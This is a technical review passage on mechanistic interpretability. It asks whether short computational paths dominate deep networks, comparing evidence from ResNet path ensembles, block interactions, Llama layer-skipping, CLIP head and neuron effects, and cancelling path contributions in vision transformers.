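No published experiment seems to truncate a deep language model with MLPs at order 0, then 1, then 2, and report the loss each time. This would take little compute, since GPT-2 Small would need only 14 passes per text, with the MLPs recomputed in every run. The existing evidence is indirect. It suggests that many of the longest paths in a deep language model matter little, but it doesn't show that order 1 or 2 would be enough, and some of it suggests it wouldn't be.

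Some published work comes close to answering this question. Chen, Xu and colleagues compared jet expansions with the outputs of the original networks, but they describe the size of the remainder as an open empirical question. Dong and colleagues tested paths of one length at a time in six-layer models. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) linearizes vision and language models and sorts their paths by whether they pass through attention, MLPs, both or neither. This doesn't measure length, since a path through both could pass through two blocks or fifty.

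Stopping a model after a few layers is also a different experiment from truncating by path order. In a twelve-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, stopping after layer 2 leaves 169 paths, all within the first two layers. Truncating at order 2 leaves 9,649 paths, including the single-head terms of layer 12. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines early stopping in recursive language models, which send the residual stream through the same blocks repeatedly. It attributes 47.9% of an apparent depth effect of 1.43 nats to the number of block applications, 54.8% to composition between blocks, and −2.8% to distinct depth. The loss from removing depth therefore doesn't directly measure what long paths contribute.

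### Short paths in residual image networks

The idea that short paths dominate predates transformers. Residual image networks (ResNets) are built from blocks that add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do, but the blocks contain convolutions instead of attention. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described a ResNet as a collection of paths, one for each choice of which blocks to enter and which to skip. A path's length is the number of blocks it enters. Their main network, trained on CIFAR-10, had 54 blocks and therefore $2^{54}$ paths.

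Deleting any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from the ResNet had no noticeable effect, except for the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. Deleting 10 random blocks raised the error to around 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network.

Veit and colleagues explain this resilience by the survival of short paths. If one deletes $d$ of $n$ blocks, the share of the paths of length $x$ that survive is

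$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}.$$

With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, the shares are:

| Path length | Share of paths that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 (the most common length) | 0.04% |

Short paths are more likely than long ones to survive when blocks are deleted. But Veit and colleagues consider paths of length 5 to 17 the effective ones, and the deletions remove most of those too. The network still classified about four in five images correctly, so the paths must duplicate one another to some extent. Deleting blocks can't separate the effect of this redundancy from the importance of short paths.

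They measured gradients to find the effective path lengths. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, chose $k$ blocks at random, and sent the gradient backward through those blocks and through the skip connections of all the others. The gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. For each path length, they multiplied the average size of this gradient by the number of paths to get the total gradient. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

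This multiplication assumes that the gradients of different paths all point in the same direction. With a constant gain of 0.25 per block, the total gradient would then be largest at a path length of about 11. If the directions were unrelated, the squared magnitudes of the gradients would add instead, and the peak would be at a length of about 3. The measured range therefore depends on an untested assumption, though this alternative favors even shorter paths. A gradient also measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, not how much a path contributes to the output.

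Veit and colleagues also trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training this network evidently doesn't require long paths, though a network trained with them may come to depend on them.

### High-order interactions in trained ResNets

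A decade later, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, found that trained ResNets do depend on combinations of many blocks. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have 8 and 16 blocks, and ran them on ImageNet photographs with every possible combination of blocks switched on. This takes 256 runs per image for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger one. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the blocks in the set $T$ are on, the interaction of a set $S$ is

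$$\Delta_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The interaction of a set $S$ of blocks is what they jointly contribute to the output beyond the contributions of all the smaller sets within $S$. Its order is the number of blocks in $S$. All the interactions, plus the output with every block off, sum exactly to the full output.

For example, the small network used above to compare definitions of order has a head and a ReLU unit. It outputs 4 with both off, 6 with only the head on, 5 with only the unit on, and 9 with both on. The head's own term is $6-4=2$, the unit's is $5-4=1$, and their interaction is $9-6-5+4=2$. If all blocks were linear, each interaction would equal the term for the path through exactly those blocks. The method therefore extends path order to nonlinear networks, with every block counting toward the order.

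In ResNet-18, the sum of squared interactions was largest at order 5. For the predicted class's logit, orders 4 to 6 accounted for 71.6% of the total and orders 1 to 3 for 14.2%. In ResNet-34, the sum peaked at order 10. The average squared size of a single interaction also grew with order and was largest for the one involving every block, so the number of possible interactions doesn't explain these peaks.

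Yan and colleagues also rebuilt the output from a limited number of interactions. Choosing the largest interactions worked substantially better than choosing low-order ones. This is the closest available result to truncating by order in a network with nonlinear blocks, but it comes from image networks without attention.

Shrinking every block's output moved the interactions to lower orders, as the calculation with gains in deep models would suggest. When the outputs were a tenth of their normal size, the average order in ResNet-18 fell from 5.0 to 1.1. But the network stopped working long before the outputs were that small. It agreed with the original network's prediction on 73% of images with outputs at 80% of normal size, and on 5% at half size.

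However, high-order interactions don't necessarily reflect long computations. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of its eight blocks is on and 0 otherwise. Removing any seven blocks leaves the output at 1, but every interaction has size 1, with a positive sign at odd orders and a negative sign at even orders. The sum of squared interactions is largest at order 4, because there are more sets of four blocks than of any other size. Truncating at orders 1, 2 and 3 gives 8, −20 and 36 instead of the full output of 1, so a low-order truncation would be useless.

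The example shows how resilience to deletion and large high-order interactions can occur together. It can't fully explain the ResNet measurements, because its interactions are all the same size, while the measured ones grew with order. Yan and colleagues also caution that the interactions aren't generally orthogonal, so their percentages describe the sizes of the terms, not the shares of the output they explain.

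### How little late layers depend on one another in Llama

For language models, the strongest evidence against very long paths comes from skipping layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, and in most experiments used ten math word problems. They measured dependence between layers without splitting the output into paths. They skipped one layer, let the rest of the model run normally, and measured the relative change in what each later layer added to the stream:

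$$\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}.$$

Here $c_l$ is layer $l$'s contribution in the ordinary run and $\bar c_l$ is its contribution after the skip. The measure is the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that a connection the model rarely uses would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later layers, yet the second-half layers were about as important for the current prediction as the earlier ones. They seem to make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction instead of building on one another's results. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later positions, apart from a few special layers near the top.

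Because the later layers in this experiment recompute their attention patterns, the result, unlike a truncation with frozen patterns, covers composition through queries and keys as well as values. But the result still allows long paths. Even if second-half layers never built on one another, a path could pass through all of the first 40 layers and then one late layer. The maximum number of layers on an important path would fall from 80 to 41, still far more than 2.

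The first half of Llama looks less suitable for truncation. Its layers affect one another more strongly, and after an early phase, their outputs tend to point against the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as the layers erasing information. A low-order truncation could fail to reproduce that erasure.

In another experiment, they subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread further. The effects on later tokens were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, as one would expect from mechanisms like induction heads. This supports the hope that a few connections explain a lot, but those connections could still form long paths.

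Harder problems didn't appear to use more of the model's depth. Csordás and colleagues calculated an average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of a math dataset and for each number of reasoning steps in a set of factual questions. The average didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. This could result from how such models learn, because the small models they trained from scratch on math did use more layers for later steps of a calculation.

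They also trained linear maps to predict the streams of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. If so, path order can rise with depth without the computation becoming more complex, because one step in a small model might correspond to several smaller steps in a large one, each of which could add to the order.

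### Direct effects of late heads in CLIP

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) measured how much of a model's output comes from direct effects. They studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Its image encoder is a transformer with MLPs. The encoder takes its final representation from one extra position, the class token, so the representation is a sum of what every layer writes there.

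One experiment replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet images, but left the MLPs' influence on later layers unchanged.

| Image encoder | Accuracy with averaged MLP direct effects | Normal accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H-14 | 76.30% | 77.95% | 1.65 |
| ViT-L-14 | 74.12% | 75.25% | 1.13 |
| ViT-B-16 | 67.04% | 70.22% | 3.18 |

Averaging the direct effects of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but averaging those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. So a few late attention layers write almost everything that distinguishes one image from another in the final representation.

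Information may still take long paths from the image to the output. A head in the last of ViT-L-14's 24 layers reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of 23 earlier attention layers and 23 earlier MLPs, and the head's direct effect includes every path that ends with it. The experiment shows where the last step takes place but doesn't measure how many steps come before it.

### Effects that pass through one later head

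CLIP's MLPs contribute little to the output directly, but they matter through later attention layers. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) calculated what each MLP neuron contributes through a single later attention head that writes directly to the output, keeping the attention weights at their recorded values. They call this a second-order effect, but it has order 1 if one counts only the attention heads after the MLP.

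In ViT-B-32, a 12-layer CLIP encoder, replacing these indirect effects with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 29.6%. A truncation that kept only direct effects would therefore omit much of what these neurons do. The largest indirect effects came from layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output.

Averaging the neurons' activations themselves affects every route, yet accuracy was higher, at 52.3%. In that experiment, later layers receive the changed stream and can partly compensate for it. They can't do this when researchers change only the calculated second-order effects in the final representation. Truncation with frozen patterns also blocks part of this compensation.

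Averages over many images can hide second-order effects. Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing that effect with its average barely changed accuracy on the other images, but doing so on the 100 images with the largest effects reduced accuracy significantly.

The effects through a single head were also easier to describe than the neurons' total effects. A neuron's most important output direction explained 48.2% of the variation in its second-order effect, compared with 11.0% for its total effect. Short routes can therefore be useful for interpretation even if they don't account for the whole output. The experiment leaves out routes that continue through another MLP or a second head, so it doesn't measure how much those routes add.

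### Chains of components in language models

Attribution graphs provide some evidence of longer chains in language models. Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths above one edge with either kind of transcoder, so direct edges from embeddings to logits can't account for all the weight. But these lengths don't include the number of heads a path passes through, so they can't be converted into path orders.

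Chen, van Stein and Plaat used Unpack to trace chains of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts from the two-name task. They started from heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, then ranked the earlier components by the credit each received. The table shows how often the expected heads appeared among the top 100 components, and the median rank of the highest-ranked expected head, counting only attention heads after the first layer.

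| Heads traced from | Expected earlier heads | Input | How often they appeared | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | S-inhibition | Queries | 100% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Induction | Values | 96% | 2 |
| S-inhibition | Duplicate-token | Values | 95% | 1 |
| Induction | Previous-token | Keys | 98% | 3 |

These results confirm that a language model with MLPs combines heads in several steps. But only the links through values would add to path order, and the table doesn't show how much of the final logit depends on the complete chain. In one prompt, the strongest route into the values of an S-inhibition head went from the repeated name's embedding through the first MLP, without passing through any earlier head. The next two routes passed through induction heads, so the S-inhibition head received input through routes of different lengths.

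The method can also give MLPs and early heads large scores just because so many paths pass through them. The expected heads stood out only after the researchers chose which input (keys, queries or values) to examine, and they knew which to choose because others had already studied the circuit. All the tests used this one task. A high total score for long paths in an unfamiliar circuit would therefore be hard to interpret.

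### Head-to-head paths that cancel in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues applied Complete Path Contribution to ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 12 heads in each of its 12 blocks. They chose two blocks at a time and grouped all paths that passed through a head in the earlier block only, the later block only, both or neither. Paths that avoided a block's heads used its skip connection. For each class, they averaged the contributions to the correct class's logit over 50 images, using the average ImageNet image as the baseline.

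| Blocks | Paths with the largest contributions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Those through neither block's heads, or only through a head in block 5 |
| 3 and 9 | Those through a head in only one of the two blocks |
| 5 and 10 | Those through a head in block 5 but not in block 10 |
| 1 and 10 | Those through neither block's heads, which carried nearly the whole output |

The pair of blocks 1 and 5 showed the same pattern in all four classes tested. The results for the other pairs come from a single class, pill bottles.

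Short paths don't necessarily dominate even when most of the output comes from paths that skip the heads in blocks 1 and 10. Those paths can still pass through heads in the other ten blocks, and through MLPs. The results for block 5 suggest that many important paths pass through a head in the middle of the network.

For blocks 1 and 5, paths through heads in both blocks had a small net contribution because their positive and negative parts nearly cancelled. These parts were also similar in size for blocks 5 and 10. Shorter paths cancel too, as in both pairs that included block 10, where paths through only that block's heads had large positive and negative parts.

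Such a small total is weak evidence that the heads' cooperation is idle. The contributions from pairs of heads changed size, and sometimes sign, between images of the same class. Suppose the correct class should lead its only rival on two images, and the head-to-head paths contribute as follows:

| | Lead without head-to-head paths | Their contribution | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
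| Image 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Their average contribution is zero, and removing them leaves the average lead at 1. But without them, the model gets the first image wrong.

Cancellation within a single image is different. If 72 pairs of heads each raise the correct class's logit by 0.05 and another 72 each lower it by 0.05, removing all 144 pairs leaves that logit unchanged, but removing only the 72 that raise it lowers it by 3.6. The small total would correctly predict the effect of dropping the whole group but would be a poor guide to the effect of any one pair. It also covers only the correct class's logit, and the same paths could change the prediction by lowering the logits of rival classes.

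Finer divisions tend to reveal more cancellation. In their handwritten-digit classifier, Liu and colleagues split the contribution of each neuron in the first hidden layer into positive and negative parts. The ratio of the parts' combined size to the net contribution was roughly three times as large for complete paths as for single connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same result. The total for a whole path order groups contributions much more coarsely than either of these, so it can hide a lot of cancellation.

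A truncation study should therefore report positive and negative contributions separately, at least for orders with few enough terms to list, so that readers can judge whether individual terms have little effect.

### Which differences come from the definitions

These studies use "short" and "long" for different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Network | What it follows or counts | What it measures |
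|---|---|---|---|
| Veit and colleagues | ResNet with 54 blocks | Blocks on a path | Gradient, error after deletion |
| Yan and colleagues | ResNets with 8 and 16 blocks | Blocks that interact | Change in logits |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Dependence between layers | Change in later layers |
| Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) | Three CLIP encoders | The last step to the output | Accuracy |
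| Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) | CLIP ViT-B-32 | One neuron, then one head | Accuracy |
| Chen, van Stein and Plaat | GPT-2 Small | Heads and MLPs in a chain, including through queries and keys | Credit for a logit |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Heads in two chosen blocks | Contribution to a logit |

The two CLIP studies seem to conflict mostly because their definitions differ. An MLP's output can have a negligible direct effect and still be essential to a later head. The 2023 study counts that head's output as a direct effect, regardless of what the head reads. The 2024 study traces the same kind of output one step further back. The encoders also differ in size and training data, but the results would be compatible even within a single encoder.

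Other differences must come from the networks. Liu and colleagues applied one method to several pairs of blocks, keeping the class and model fixed, and the division between paths changed with the blocks' positions. Csordás and colleagues used one intervention on both Llama and small models trained from scratch, but only the small models clearly used more layers for later steps. Even under a fixed definition, the division between short and long paths may vary with position in the network and with training.

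In ResNets, Veit and colleagues found effective paths with lengths centred on about 21% of the network's 54 blocks, while the interactions that Yan and colleagues measured peaked at about 63% of 8 or 16 blocks. This gap could plausibly come from the measurements, since one used gradients in a working network and the other used outputs with blocks switched off, or from the networks, which differ in depth, training data and block design. ResNet-18 has only 256 paths, so one could measure the gradient through every path and compare the result directly with the interactions in the same network.
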